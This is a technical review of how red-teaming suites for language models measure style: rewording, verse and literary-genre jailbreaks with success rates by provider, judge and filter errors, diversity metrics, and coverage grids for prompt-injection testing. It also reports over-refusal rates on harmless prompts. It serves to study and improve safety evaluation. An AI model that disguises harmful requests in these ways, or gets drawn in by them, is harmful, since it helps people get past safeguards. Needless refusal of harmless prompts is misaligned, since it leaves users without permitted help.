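Gemini 2.5 Flash is the clearest example of how equal totals can hide changes on individual requests. It gave unsafe answers to 15.1% of requests in the original form, in Chinese and in the mixed form, but the failures were not all on the same requests. 20 requests that got safe answers in the original form got unsafe ones in at least one other form.

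Zhou and colleagues measured a noise floor by repeating the original requests, which produced no new failures, while rewording them produced new failures on 5% to 13% of requests. They emphasise that the any-of-five rate exceeded the worst single form by 3.3 to 12.9 points, with confidence intervals above zero for every model, but this is weaker evidence because an any-of-five rate can never be lower than the worst of the five.

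Judge errors could account for some of these new failures. If the judge wrongly flags 1.5% of safe answers and each request has four reworded forms, it would report false new failures on about 6% (1 − 0.985⁴) of the requests whose original wording got a safe answer. The noise floor rules out purely random errors of this size, but not errors triggered by an answer's content, because repeated answers to one prompt tend to have similar content. When GPT-4o rejudged 250 answers, it and the original judge each flagged about 20 as unsafe but agreed on only 14.

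False positives accumulate faster when an attack makes many attempts. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) had people label 6,642 answers that an automated judge had flagged as harmful. People rated 5,205 of these answers harmless. Some of the attacks that produced the answers tried a request up to 10,000 times.

Even if every new failure is real, the experiment doesn't show that style caused it. A typo or a swapped synonym might cause failures on the same borderline requests, and near-identical paraphrases would have tested this. The five forms also don't include slang, dialect or an emotional tone. Two of them mainly change the language, which is context rather than style. Three of the four reworded forms came from the same translation software, and all five models date from 2024 or 2025. The noise floor covers GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3 but not Gemini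 2.5 Pro, where rewording had the largest effect.

The results on harmless prompts suggest that the problem is general unpredictability. Rewording made models newly refuse 6% to 18% of these prompts, and for two of the five models that share was larger than the share of harmful requests that newly got unsafe responses. The two rates are only roughly comparable, though, because the harmless and harmful prompts cover different topics.

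Zhou and colleagues also calculated how many forms a tester would need. One form chosen at random found 53% of the requests that failed in any of the five, two found 73%, three 85% and four 93%. The original wording found slightly more than a random form, about 58% on average. The total reaches 100% at five forms only because the experiment stopped there. The fifth form still added 7 percentage points, so a sixth would probably have found more failing requests.

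### Noise floors elsewhere are higher

A noise floor of zero at temperature 0 in one setup doesn't mean it will be zero in others. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) ran 876 harmful prompts on four small open models, five times at each of four temperatures. The label changed at least once for 5% to 12% of prompts at temperature 0, depending on the model, and for 13% to 24% at temperature 1.

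These rates are not directly comparable with Zhou and colleagues' zero, because Larsen's judge had three labels (refusal, partial answer and full answer), so a move from a refusal to a hedged reply counts as a change. Across all 20 runs, 24.9% of prompts changed label, but only 11.4% did when partial answers counted as refusals. The judge also added noise by giving different labels to identical answers. This happened for 9 of the 154 prompts to which Qwen 2.5 7B gave exactly the same answer five times.

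The amount of noise also depends on the topic. Requests about copyrighted material were by far the least stable in Larsen's set. For 89% of them, fewer than 16 of the 20 runs gave the same label. Zhou and colleagues' four harm categories don't include copyright, which may partly explain why they found so little noise.

Commercial models at their default settings also vary in how they respond to the same prompt. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* reports a test in which models that had refused a prompt once received it four more times. The prompts came from outside the harmful test sets. The share of prompts that got a mixture of refusals and answers ranged from 1.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 15.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A looser rule for disputed labels raised the share to between 21.8% and 34.5%, depending on the model.

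A tester who sends each wording once at default settings could easily mistake this variation for an effect of style. Taking more samples helps, but only gradually. For Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1, Larsen found that a single answer matched the majority of five answers 90.3% of the time, while the majority of three did so 94.8% of the time. The original wording needs as many repeats as the new ones.

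### When a rewrite hides the request

Rewrites that disguise a request have much larger effects. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek-R1 turn 1,200 harmful prompts into verse. The prompts came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. Across 25 models, the attack success rate rose from 8.1% in prose to 43.1% in verse. Each model received each version once, so extra attempts can't explain the increase.

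The effect depended heavily on who made the model. Success rates rose from 9.9% to 72.0% for DeepSeek's models and from 8.9% to 65.8% for Google's, but only from 1.8% to 8.7% for OpenAI's and from 2.1% to 5.2% for Anthropic's. Twenty handwritten poems had an even higher average success rate, 62%, but that figure is harder to interpret because the same 20 requests have no prose version for comparison.

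Rewriting a request as verse can change its meaning as well as its style, because metaphor can obscure what the request is about. The converted poems were checked for whether they still belonged to the same hazard category, so a poem could pass even if its request was vaguer than the original.

In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, published in April 2026, the same research group (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues) rewrote AILuminate prompts in five ways that borrow from literature and scholarship, and tested 31 models. The original prompts succeeded 3.84% of the time and the rewritten ones about 55%, ranging from 36.8% for the weakest method to 64.7% for the strongest. Anthropic's models had the lowest average attack success rate of any provider, 16.7%, while OpenAI's and Qwen's were around 42% and several providers' were above 65%. Individual models ranged from 9.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6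 to 81.0% for Gemini 3 Flash.

Each rewrite puts the request into an unfamiliar genre and also gives the model an analytical task, such as interpreting the text, whose result is the harmful content. The prompt contains no plain request, because working out the request is part of the task. Either change could therefore contribute to the result that Galisai and colleagues describe as a lack of "stylistic robustness". Separating the effects of genre and a hidden goal would take four versions of each prompt (neither change, each change alone, and both), but the benchmark has only two.

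| | Request stated openly | Request hidden in an analytical task |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prose | 3.84% | Not tested |
| Literary or scholarly genre | Not tested | About 55% |

Five models appear in both this benchmark and the poetry experiment, so comparing their results gives a rough idea of what the hidden task adds. The converted poems also had to end with a clear instruction, so they disguise the request less. The table shows attack success rates in percent, and the prose figures come from the poetry experiment.

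| Model | Prose | Verse | Genre plus hidden task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.3 | 0.6 | 25.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.8 | 8.9 | 55.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.9 | 23.3 | 59.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.1 | 43.4 | 63.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 11.5 | 49.6 | 61.5 |

For Claude Haiku 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b, verse made little difference and nearly all the increase came with the hidden task. For the two Llama models, verse alone produced most of the increase. Models with similar scores on the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark may therefore have different weaknesses.

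Part of the increase may come from the judges. In Galisai and colleagues' benchmark, the judges saw only the model's answer, without the request, and were told to choose "unsafe" when uncertain. Refusing is one of the criteria for "safe", so a harmless literary analysis could still count as a successful attack. This criterion would barely affect the plain prompts, which models mostly refuse, but it could inflate the attack success rate for the rewritten ones. Galisai and colleagues report no test of whether the rewrites kept their meaning.

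The two 2026 experiments got such different results mainly because they tested different things. Zhou and colleagues mostly left the request in plain view and checked its meaning, and their judge, which could see the original request, looked for useful harmful content. Galisai and colleagues hid the request and used a stricter judge. The age of the models can't explain the difference, since the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark used newer ones, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Its 51-point gap is good evidence that disguised requests still work on many models, but a poor estimate of the effect of asking openly in an unusual style.

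### Filters and models refuse separately

Commercial developers often add an input filter to a model, which can block a request before the model finishes answering, and an output filter. A refusal can come from either filter or from the model itself, so a test that counts refusals from only one of these sources can be badly misleading.

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* counts filter interventions and model refusals separately for 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets. For Anthropic's Opus 5, the input filter blocked 794 prompts and the model refused 790. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the filter blocked 146 and the model refused 1,029. Haiku 4.5 had no input blocks and refused 1,990. Output filters intervened only four times across all six models.

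Opus 5 and the filter together stopped 94.3% of the harmful prompts from HarmBench. The model wrote refusals to 59.7%, and the filter blocked another 34.6%. Counting only written refusals makes Opus 5 look far less safe than the smaller Haiku 4.5, which refused 98.4%. The filter also caused most of Opus 5's over-refusal on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of borderline harmless prompts, where the filter blocked 17.4% and the model refused 6.2%.

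Counting only the model's written refusals could easily distort a test of style, because a filter and a model may react to different features of a prompt. Suppose that out of 100 plain requests, the filter blocks 30, the model refuses 60 and 10 get an answer. When the same requests are written in slang, the filter blocks 10, the model refuses 80 and 10 still get an answer. The user is equally likely to succeed either way, but a tester who looks only at written refusals would conclude that slang makes the model more cautious. Providers' interfaces usually return a code when a filter stops a request, so testers can record filter blocks and model refusals separately.

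Searching for refusal phrases overcounts refusals for some models and undercounts them for others. On the same 7,664 prompts, a phrase search gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, while the judges gave it 20.9%, because the model often opened with a refusal and then answered. For Opus 5, which refuses in a more conversational way, the search found a rate of 7.0% and the judges found 11.5%.

### One set of answers, many success rates

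A judge model used in place of the phrase search can still make many errors. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) tested four judges on 596 human-labelled answers. The right-hand column is derived from Gao's accuracy figures for each judge.

| Judge | Harmful answers caught | Attack success rate it would report |
|---|---|---|
| Human majority | | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier, trained for the task | 97% | 53% |
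| Phi-3.5-mini, a general chat model | 65% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, a general chat model | 17% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, a general chat model | 6% | 3% |

The three chat models are small, and Gao didn't tune their instructions, so larger judges should do better. But even a strong judge can give very different results depending on its instructions. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) tested 12 sets of instructions for Claude Sonnet 4.6, all with the same definition of harm, on one set of answers from six models. DeepSeek V3's measured rate of harmful answers ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Rewording the instructions without changing their structure was enough to shift this rate by 20 percentage points.

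That is far more than the only significant increase in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, which was 5.9 points, so success rates from studies with different judges are hardly comparable. But most of the instability came from copyright requests, which made up a quarter of the set. Their rate moved by 39.6 points, while no other category moved by more than 5.4. GPT-4.1's overall rate stayed between 3.2% and 5.2% throughout. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment can't show which instructions were best.

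Gao recommends correcting a reported success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that really are harmful. This works reasonably well for the HarmBench classifier on Gao's own data, where it turns 53% into 44%. But precision falls when harmful answers are rare, as they usually are for a well-defended model. The classifier wrongly flagged about 16% of the harmless answers. If it did the same for a model that gives harmful answers 5% of the time, it would report a success rate of 20%, and multiplying by the old precision would still leave 17%. A safer correction takes the earlier formula for the rate that testers should expect to measure and solves it for the true rate:

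true rate = (reported rate − share of harmless answers wrongly flagged) ÷ (share of harmful answers caught − share of harmless answers wrongly flagged).

With these figures, it gives the correct 5%. It still assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same across sets of answers, and Schwinn and colleagues give good reason to doubt that. They tested four published judges on 2,746 answers from several attacks and models, half of them harmful, and the judges on average did only slightly better than chance. These answers were unusually hard to judge because another judge had already flagged them all as harmful, but accuracy also varied with the attack, the model and the topic.

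The style of the answer can also mislead a judge. When Gao put a one-sentence refusal before harmful answers, the three chat models reversed 39% to 88% of the verdicts they had previously got right, while the HarmBench classifier reversed 0.4%. If polite requests tend to draw more apologetic answers, a judge with this weakness would make polite requests look safer than they are. Testers who compare styles therefore need human labels for answers to requests in each style.

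## Diversity scores and how to make them measure style

To check whether a red-teaming suite varies in style, researchers often compute a diversity score, a single number for how varied the suite is. These scores are convenient because they need no style labels, but most respond mainly to topics or repeated words.

### Five scores on two small suites

Suite A asks about five topics in one flat register. Suite B asks about egg-free pancakes in five registers, so it covers more styles.

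| Suite A | Suite B |
|---|---|
| How do I bake bread? | How do I make pancakes without eggs? |
| How do I train puppies? | Kindly advise how one prepares pancakes without eggs. |
| How do I fix bicycles? | yo whats the move for pancakes w no eggs |
| How do I grow tomatoes? | HELP!! NO EGGS!! pancakes how??? |
| How do I learn chess? | Prithee, how be eggless pancakes made? |

The simplest scores count n-grams, which are runs of n words in a row. *ReviewAgents* (2025) gives the formula for one of them, distinct-n:

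distinct-n = number of different n-grams ÷ total number of n-grams.

Each prompt in suite A has five words and so four pairs of neighbouring words, which makes 20 pairs in all. "How do" and "do I" occur in every prompt, and the other ten pairs occur once each. That makes 12 different pairs, so distinct-2 is 12 ÷ 20 = 0.60. Suite B has 27 different pairs out of 30, so its distinct-2 is 0.90.

N-gram entropy also takes account of how often each n-gram occurs. If p(g) is the share of all n-grams that are g, then

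entropy = − sum over all g of p(g) × log₂ p(g).

In suite A, two pairs each have a share of 5/20 and ten each have a share of 1/20, so the entropy is 2 × (0.25 × 2) + 10 × (0.05 × 4.32) = 3.16 bits. Suite B's entropy is 4.71 bits.

BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures how much of a text's wording also appears in a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU uses the rest of the suite as the references. As *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) defines it,

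Self-BLEU = average over all prompts of BLEU(prompt, all the other prompts).

A lower Self-BLEU means more diversity. BLEU usually compares runs of one to four words, but runs of one and two words are enough for prompts this short. In "How do I bake bread?", three of the five words and two of the four pairs also occur elsewhere in suite A. Its BLEU is therefore √(0.6 × 0.5) = 0.55, and the other four prompts have the same score. Suite B averages 0.29, without BLEU's penalty for short texts.

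All three word-based scores rank B above A, but only because A keeps repeating "How do I". Suppose A's prompts were instead "Explain bread baking", "Describe puppy training", "Outline bicycle repair", "Summarise tomato growing" and "Introduce chess strategy". No word would occur twice, so distinct-2 would be 1 and Self-BLEU would be 0. A would then beat B on both scores, although its register would vary as little as before.

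The other two scores use embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a list of numbers, and ordinary sentence embeddings place texts with similar meanings close together. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. The mean pairwise cosine distance is

mean distance = average over all pairs of prompts of (1 − cosine similarity).

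The Vendi score starts from the same similarities. *The Vendi Score* (2022) defines it as the exponential of an entropy. For N prompts, a tester puts all the similarities in an N-by-N table, divides every entry by N and finds the table's eigenvalues λ, which describe how the variation divides among independent directions. Then

Vendi score = exp(− sum of λ × ln λ).

The result works like an effective number of different prompts. It is 1 if all N prompts are identical and N if they have nothing in common.

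Suppose an embedding model gives topic a weight of 0.8 and style 0.2. Two prompts from suite A share only their style, so their similarity is 0.2 and their distance 0.8. Two prompts from suite B share only their topic, so their similarity is 0.8 and their distance 0.2. When every pair among five prompts has the same similarity s, one eigenvalue is (1 + 4s)/5 and the other four are (1 − s)/5. That gives a Vendi score of 4.7 for A and 1.9 for B.

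| Score | Suite A | Suite B | Ranked as more diverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-2 | 0.60 | 0.90 | B |
| Entropy of word pairs | 3.16 bits | 4.71 bits | B |
| Self-BLEU (lower is more diverse) | 0.55 | 0.29 | B |
| Mean pairwise distance, imagined model | 0.80 | 0.20 | A |
| Vendi score, imagined model | 4.7 | 1.9 | A |

### How strongly embeddings follow topic

The weights of 0.8 and 0.2 are invented, but real models also give content more weight than style. *StyleDistance* (Patel, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports a test in which a model must match a sentence either to one in the same style with different content or to one with the same content in a different style. RoBERTa, a general language model, chose the style match only 5% of the time. When content gave no clue, it matched styles correctly 90% of the time, so its embeddings do contain information about style.

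Patel and colleagues also had GPT-4 write pairs of near-paraphrases that differ in one feature of style, such as formality. An ordinary sentence-embedding model gave these pairs an average similarity of 0.88, so deliberately changing the style lowered similarity by only about 0.12 from the score of 1 that identical sentences get.

However, embedding distance does not always favour many topics over many styles. *RedTopic* includes a test much like the contrast between A and B, using jailbreak prompts from an existing collection. Sets with one template and many harmful topics had sentence distances of 0.21, 0.27 and 0.24. Sets with many templates and one category of harm had distances of 0.50, 0.26 and 0.49, so varied templates scored about twice as high as varied topics in two of the three cases. Jailbreak templates often contain a long scenario, which probably makes up most of the embedded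 text. If so, the score mixes topic, style and storyline according to how many words each takes up.

### What the scores have shown in red teaming

Perez and colleagues introduced Self-BLEU to automated red teaming in 2022, four years after Zhu and colleagues proposed it for testing text generators. They compared questions from several attacker models with 2,598 questions written by paid human adversaries. One trained attacker matched the humans on both Self-BLEU and the share of questions that drew offensive answers. But 36% of the human questions were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19% for any attacker trained by reinforcement learning. Self-BLEU did not reflect this difference, which is probably partly a difference in tone.

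Prompts can also score well on word-level diversity while repeating the same topics. Those from the attack method CALM scored 0.209, nearly as high as the 0.219 for RedTopic's own method, but they repeatedly involved assassins. Their topic diversity was 0.011, compared with 0.139 for RedTopic.

RedTopic measures topic diversity using embeddings from LLaMA-Guard, a safety classifier that sorts text by type of harm. Sets with one template and many topics scored 0.11 to 0.15, while sets with many templates and one topic scored 0.03 to 0.05, as they should on a topic measure. Two other safety classifiers did not consistently separate the two kinds of set. Researchers could test a style measure the same way, but the sets with varied styles should score higher.

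In *OpenRT*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the diversity of many attack methods used against GPT-5.2, measured as the mean pairwise distance between successful prompts. The table shows some of these scores alongside the methods' success rates.

| Attack method | Diversity | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| EvoSynth | 0.820 | 99.0 |
| X-Teaming | 0.795 | 75.5 |
| PAIR | 0.787 | 38.5 |
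| HADES | 0.604 | 0.0 |
| AutoDAN | 0.599 | 2.0 |
| Mousetrap | 0.174 | 97.5 |
| SeqAR | 0.087 | 25.0 |
| JOOD | below 0.001 | 65.0 |
| Rainbow Teaming | below 0.001 | 0.5 |

More diverse prompts don't reliably succeed more often. Mousetrap's prompts were similar to one another and almost always worked, while AutoDAN's were fairly diverse and almost never did.

The near-zero score for Rainbow Teaming is surprising because Samvelyan and colleagues designed it in 2024 to generate diverse adversarial prompts. Wang and colleagues conclude that it produces virtually identical ones. But every success rate is a multiple of 0.5 percentage points, which suggests 200 requests, so Rainbow Teaming's 0.5% would be a single success. One prompt has no pairs to compare, and a program may report zero in that case.

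HADES complicates this explanation because it scored 0.604 with a success rate of zero, which should be impossible if the scores cover only successful prompts. Perhaps some scores include failed prompts or come from a different run. Repeating the calculation for Hunyuan-A13B, on which Rainbow Teaming succeeded 96.5% of the time, would give a much better estimate.

JOOD's score may be just as misleading. JOOD is an image attack, so much of its variety is probably in the pictures, which a text embedding cannot detect.

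### Length, padding and repeated outliers

Longer texts tend to get lower distinct-n scores. *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) explains that a related measure, the ratio of different words to total words, falls with length because each additional word is less likely to be new. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) adds up distinct-n for runs of one to four words, so the highest possible score is 4. Full news articles, averaging 452 words, scored 2.64, while their first three sentences scored 3.04. Self-BLEU correlated only weakly with length.

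Testers can reduce the problem by cutting every text to the length of the shortest. This makes the scores comparable, but it can remove a real difference in style, since some people ramble and others write only a few words. Testers also have to recalculate all the scores whenever someone adds a suite with shorter prompts.

Padding prompts can raise a diversity score without making their style more varied. Adding two random words to each prompt in suite A, different ones each time, raises distinct-2 from 0.60 to 0.73. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) found that an attacker model rewarded for diversity added arbitrary text to its prompts, so they introduced a length penalty.

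An attacker rewarded for its prompts' mean distance from past prompts can also game the score by finding one outlier and repeating it, as Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *DiveR-CT*. Suppose the attacker has sent 99 near-identical prompts, then finds a new one at distance 1 from all of them and sends it 16 times. Another copy would still have a mean distance of 0.86 from the past prompts. Zhao and colleagues instead reward the mean distance from the 16 most similar past prompts, which would be zero for that copy.

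Even without gaming, mean distance can miss large differences in how many styles a suite contains. Suppose prompts are at distance 0 if they share a style and at distance 1 if they don't. A large suite split evenly between two styles has a mean distance of 0.5. So does a large suite with ten styles in which one makes up 70% of the prompts and the other nine share the rest equally. The Vendi score is 2.0 for the first suite and 3.6 for the second.

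*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 embedding-based scores on sets of 10,000 items. The sets varied in the number of categories, how evenly the items were spread across them, and how far apart the categories were, and the test was whether each score ranked the sets correctly by diversity. Mean pairwise distance did fairly well on simulated data, but its average correlation with the correct ranking fell by about half on sentences from Wikipedia, and the paper advises against using it at all. Graph Entropy, which summarises a network built from the embeddings, did best on the Wikipedia sentences, with an average correlation of 0.88. The Vendi score reached 0.77.

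That advice seems sound, but their categories for real text were topics, so the ranking may not hold for style. Their results also show that a better formula cannot make up for the wrong embedding, since scores based on an embedding trained to represent style could not measure diversity of topic. Testers who use ordinary embeddings have the opposite problem, because the scores cannot measure diversity of style.

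### Within-seed spread

Testers can keep topic out of the score by comparing only prompts that ask for the same thing. For each seed request, they average the distance between its surface forms, then average the results over all the seed requests:

within-seed spread = average over seed requests of (average distance between pairs of surface forms of that request).

Under the imagined embedding model from before, 25 prompts that cover five topics in all five registers have a mean pairwise distance of 0.83. If all 25 prompts are in the flat register instead, with five near-copies for each topic, the mean distance is still 0.67. Within-seed spread falls from 0.20 to 0, which correctly reflects the loss of all variety in style. Within-seed spread is undefined for suite A because each topic has only one wording.

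The main weakness of within-seed spread is that it includes any difference between two wordings. It rises if a rewrite changes the request, or only swaps in synonyms and keeps the same register.

Within-seed spread also cannot distinguish a suite that uses the same five registers for every request from one that uses different registers for each request, although the second covers far more styles. To tell them apart, testers need a list of the styles.

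People can check this measure fairly easily, because each comparison involves only a few prompts. Raters would first remove any wording that changes the request. They would then see two sets of wordings of the same request and choose the set that varies more in style. If within-seed spread measures variety in style, the sets they choose should usually have the higher spread. The question should ask specifically about style, because people asked to judge diversity tend to confuse it with quality, as *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* warns.

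### Subtracting the goal from the embedding

Beutel and colleagues, at OpenAI, tried to remove the topic from the embedding itself. They had noticed that attacks with different harmful goals could follow nearly the same pattern, such as a request for a satirical opinion piece. They therefore trained an attacker model to make a series of attempts at each goal and rewarded it for differing in style from its earlier attempts. The calculation has four steps:

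1. Embed a plain example of every attack goal in the current batch.
2. Find a set of perpendicular directions, Q, that spans all these embeddings. This is the goal subspace.
3. Subtract from each attack's embedding φ(p) the part that lies in the goal subspace. With P = Q(QᵀQ)⁻¹Qᵀ, the remainder is φ_style(p) = φ(p) − φ(p)P.
4. Compare the remainders. The style distance of a new attack is 1 minus its highest cosine similarity to any earlier attempt.

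For example, suppose two prompts with the same goal have the embeddings (0.9, 0.44, 0) and (0.9, 0, 0.44), and the first number encodes the goal. Their cosine distance is only 0.19. Removing the first number raises it to 1, because the remaining vectors are orthogonal.

Beutel and colleagues tested the method on GPT-4 Turbo, with three training runs for each trained attacker. These are the results for jailbreaks. Both diversity columns are average cosine distances, and the style column uses the remainders.

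| Attacker model | Overall diversity | Style diversity | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, shown one example | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
| Rewarded for success, with a length penalty | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% |
| Rewarded for ordinary distance from earlier attempts | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% |
| Rewarded for style distance from earlier attempts | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% |

Rewarding style distance raised style diversity from 0.38 to 0.48 and left overall diversity about the same. On prompt injection, it raised style diversity from 0.50 to 0.62, while attack success fell from 42% to 35%. The runs varied a lot, so the size of these changes is uncertain. The style diversity score is also almost the same measure that the attacker was trained to improve, so the gains show that the training worked but not that people would see more styles.

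The remainder may not be purely style. The example attacks have their own style, and subtracting them removes some of that style along with the goal. The jailbreak attackers also largely strayed from their assigned goals. The two attackers that made repeated attempts got GPT-4 Turbo to do the specific harmful thing they were assigned only 3% of the time, even though most of their attacks produced something harmful. If an attack is about another topic, subtracting the assigned goal leaves that topic in the remainder, where it counts as style.

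The untrained attacker's style diversity score of 0.78, the highest of any method, also looks suspicious, because in the published prompt-injection samples the attacker mostly repeats the example it was given. Subtracting the example's vector from a near-copy's leaves a very short vector, but cosine similarity ignores length, so trivial differences could count as large changes of style.

Beutel and colleagues read and compared some of the prompts and noticed that a rival method's attacks looked fairly uniform despite a seemingly high diversity score. They did not collect human ratings of style. In a proper check, people would rate how similar pairs of attacks are in style, regardless of topic, and researchers would test whether style distance predicts these ratings better than ordinary distance does. The pairs should include near-copies of the examples, where the method seems most likely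 to fail.

### Embeddings trained on style

Style embeddings are supposed to place texts in similar styles close together, regardless of subject. Training them takes many examples, so researchers often use authorship in place of style labels. The model learns to put two texts by the same author closer together than texts by different authors. But people often write about the same subjects, so the model may learn to recognise subjects rather than style.

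Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022) reduced this problem in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?* by training a model on 210,000 examples from Reddit. Each example had two posts by one author and a third by someone else, taken from the same conversation as one of the first two, so topic was a much less useful clue. A model trained with random posts by other authors scored 0.79 at recognising authors (0.5 is chance) when the test also used random posts, but 0.58 when the other author's post came from the same conversation. The model trained on shared conversations scored 0.71 and 0.69 on the same two tests, so it relied much less on topic.

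Patel and colleagues controlled content more directly by having GPT-4 write pairs of near-paraphrases, 100 for each of 40 style features. They trained the model to group sentences that share a feature and separate paraphrases that do not. The table shows how often three models chose style over content in the test described earlier. A model that ignored content and recognised style perfectly would score 100%.

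| Feature | RoBERTa | Wegmann and colleagues' model | StyleDistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | 9% | 70% | 72% |
| Complexity | 1% | 27% | 25% |
| Digits in place of letters | 13% | 3% | 12% |
| Contractions | 0% | 2% | 20% |
| Emoji | 3% | 7% | 15% |
| Average | 5% | 22% | 29% |

The style embeddings are a large improvement for formality, but for the other four features they still match texts by content more often than by style. A tester who used StyleDistance to compare suites A and B could therefore get a score that mostly reflects topic.

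Comparing style embeddings only among prompts based on the same seed request avoids most of this conflict, because the topic stays the same. But ordinary embeddings may then work just as well. When content could not be used to identify the style, RoBERTa, a general-purpose model, matched styles correctly 90% of the time, compared with 87% for StyleDistance and 77% for Wegmann and colleagues' model. Specialised embeddings are therefore most useful for comparing prompts on different topics, although they are also least reliable for those comparisons.

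Before relying on either model, testers should check it on prompts like their own, since Reddit posts and GPT-4's single sentences differ greatly from a long role-play prompt. They can show people a prompt and two others, one that shares its style and one that shares its topic, and ask which of the two is written more like the first. The model's choices should match people's choices about as often as two people agree with each other. A model may do well on formality and badly on fear or dialect, so testers should measure each style separately.

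### Counting features that people can read

Testers can also count features directly, such as misspellings, words in capitals, contractions, and politeness markers like "please" and "kindly". The spread of each count across prompts shows how much the suite varies in that feature.

Suite A has no politeness markers, misspellings or words in capitals apart from "I", so all five prompts have the same profile. In suite B, one prompt has a politeness marker, one has the spellings "whats" and "w", and one has three words in capitals. B therefore has four profiles, although it has five registers. The "Prithee" prompt has the same profile as the plain one because the counts don't include archaic words.

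Grammatical variety can also be measured separately from topic. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* replaces each word with its part of speech and then looks for repetition. All five prompts in suite A become adverb, auxiliary, pronoun, verb, noun, and distinct-2 falls from 0.60 to 0.20. The rewritten version with no repeated words falls from 1 to 0.20. Suite B still scores about 0.67, depending on how the software labels words like "whats". This correctly ranks suite B above suite A, and avoiding repeated words no longer raises the score. But the method would miss a change from cheerful to frightened wording if the grammar stayed the same, and labelling software may make more mistakes with dialect and slang.

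Formality and humour are harder to count, so researchers may ask a language model to label them, but the labels can then reflect topic as well as style. In Patel and colleagues' comparison, LISA, a style representation with readable features that language models helped to label, favoured style over content only 3% of the time, even less often than RoBERTa.

Readable features are the easiest measure to validate, because people can judge each one separately. Patel and colleagues had 73 graduate students judge their GPT-4 sentences, with ten students per item. The students agreed with the intended label 92% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their agreement with each other was only moderate, at 0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, partly because features such as humour are subjective. For a red-teaming suite, raters could judge the formality and politeness of a sample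 of prompts without seeing the automatic counts. Even a precise score means little for a feature that raters often disagree about.

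## Counting the styles covered and estimating the styles missed

A style grid can help a suite's makers find the styles they left out, which a diversity score can't identify. The grid has an axis for each thing the prompts should vary in, such as the kind of harm, the style or tone, and the context. The makers can see from the empty cells which prompts to write next.

### Filling a grid

The makers list the categories on each axis, label every prompt, and count the prompts in each cell. Here is an invented suite of 20 prompts, with context left out to keep the table small.

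| | Plain | Formal | Panicked | Slang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Weapons | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Harassment | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Cell coverage is the share of cells that contain at least one prompt, here 9 of 12, or 75%. The suite has no panicked request about fraud, for example, but checking each axis separately would miss this gap because every harm and every style appears somewhere. The problem gets worse as grids grow. Ten prompts can cover ten harms and ten styles, but they fill at most 10 of the 100 cells. Adding five contexts makes 500 cells, so a suite of 200 prompts leaves at least 300 empty. Some attack generators try to fill every cell of a grid. Rainbow Teaming, for example, looks for an attack for every combination of risk category and attack style.

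Cell coverage treats a cell with one prompt the same as a cell with fifty. Two other measures take account of how evenly the prompts are spread. If p is the share of prompts in a style and K is the number of styles on the list, then

Gini-Simpson index = 1 − sum over styles of p²

normalised entropy = − (sum over styles of p × ln p) ÷ ln K.

The Gini-Simpson index is the chance that two random draws from the suite have different styles. Normalised entropy runs from 0, when every prompt has the same style, to 1, when all K styles are equally common. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) reports both measures for a program that searches AI agents for prompt-injection weaknesses.

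In the invented suite, the four styles have shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%. The squared shares add up to 0.52, so the Gini-Simpson index is 0.48. The entropy is 0.94, and dividing it by ln 4 gives a normalised entropy of 0.68. The table compares this suite with two others.

| Shares of the four styles | Styles covered | Gini-Simpson | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 4 of 4 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
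| 50%, 50%, 0%, 0% | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 25% each | 4 of 4 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

The two-style suite scores slightly higher on the Gini-Simpson index than the first suite, which has all four styles, because squaring makes small shares negligible. The first suite scores higher on normalised entropy, but only if K includes styles that have no prompts. With K set to 2, the two-style suite would get a perfect score. Anyone who publishes a normalised entropy should therefore also publish the list of styles.

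Even a filled cell may be barely tested. Suppose a model refuses both of the panicked prompts in the invented suite. At 95% confidence, its true failure rate on panicked prompts could still be as high as 78%. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 refusals in a row on independently chosen panicked prompts.

### Cells tried and cells where an attack worked

He and colleagues sort attacks into cells, each combining a harmful consequence, an injection method and the place where the injected text sits, such as a calendar entry. They count a cell as covered only if an attack in it succeeded. Damianakis and Psounis apply the same rule in AutoPI. They sort injections with a taxonomy of six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques, and define technique coverage as the share of these that produced at least one successful injection.

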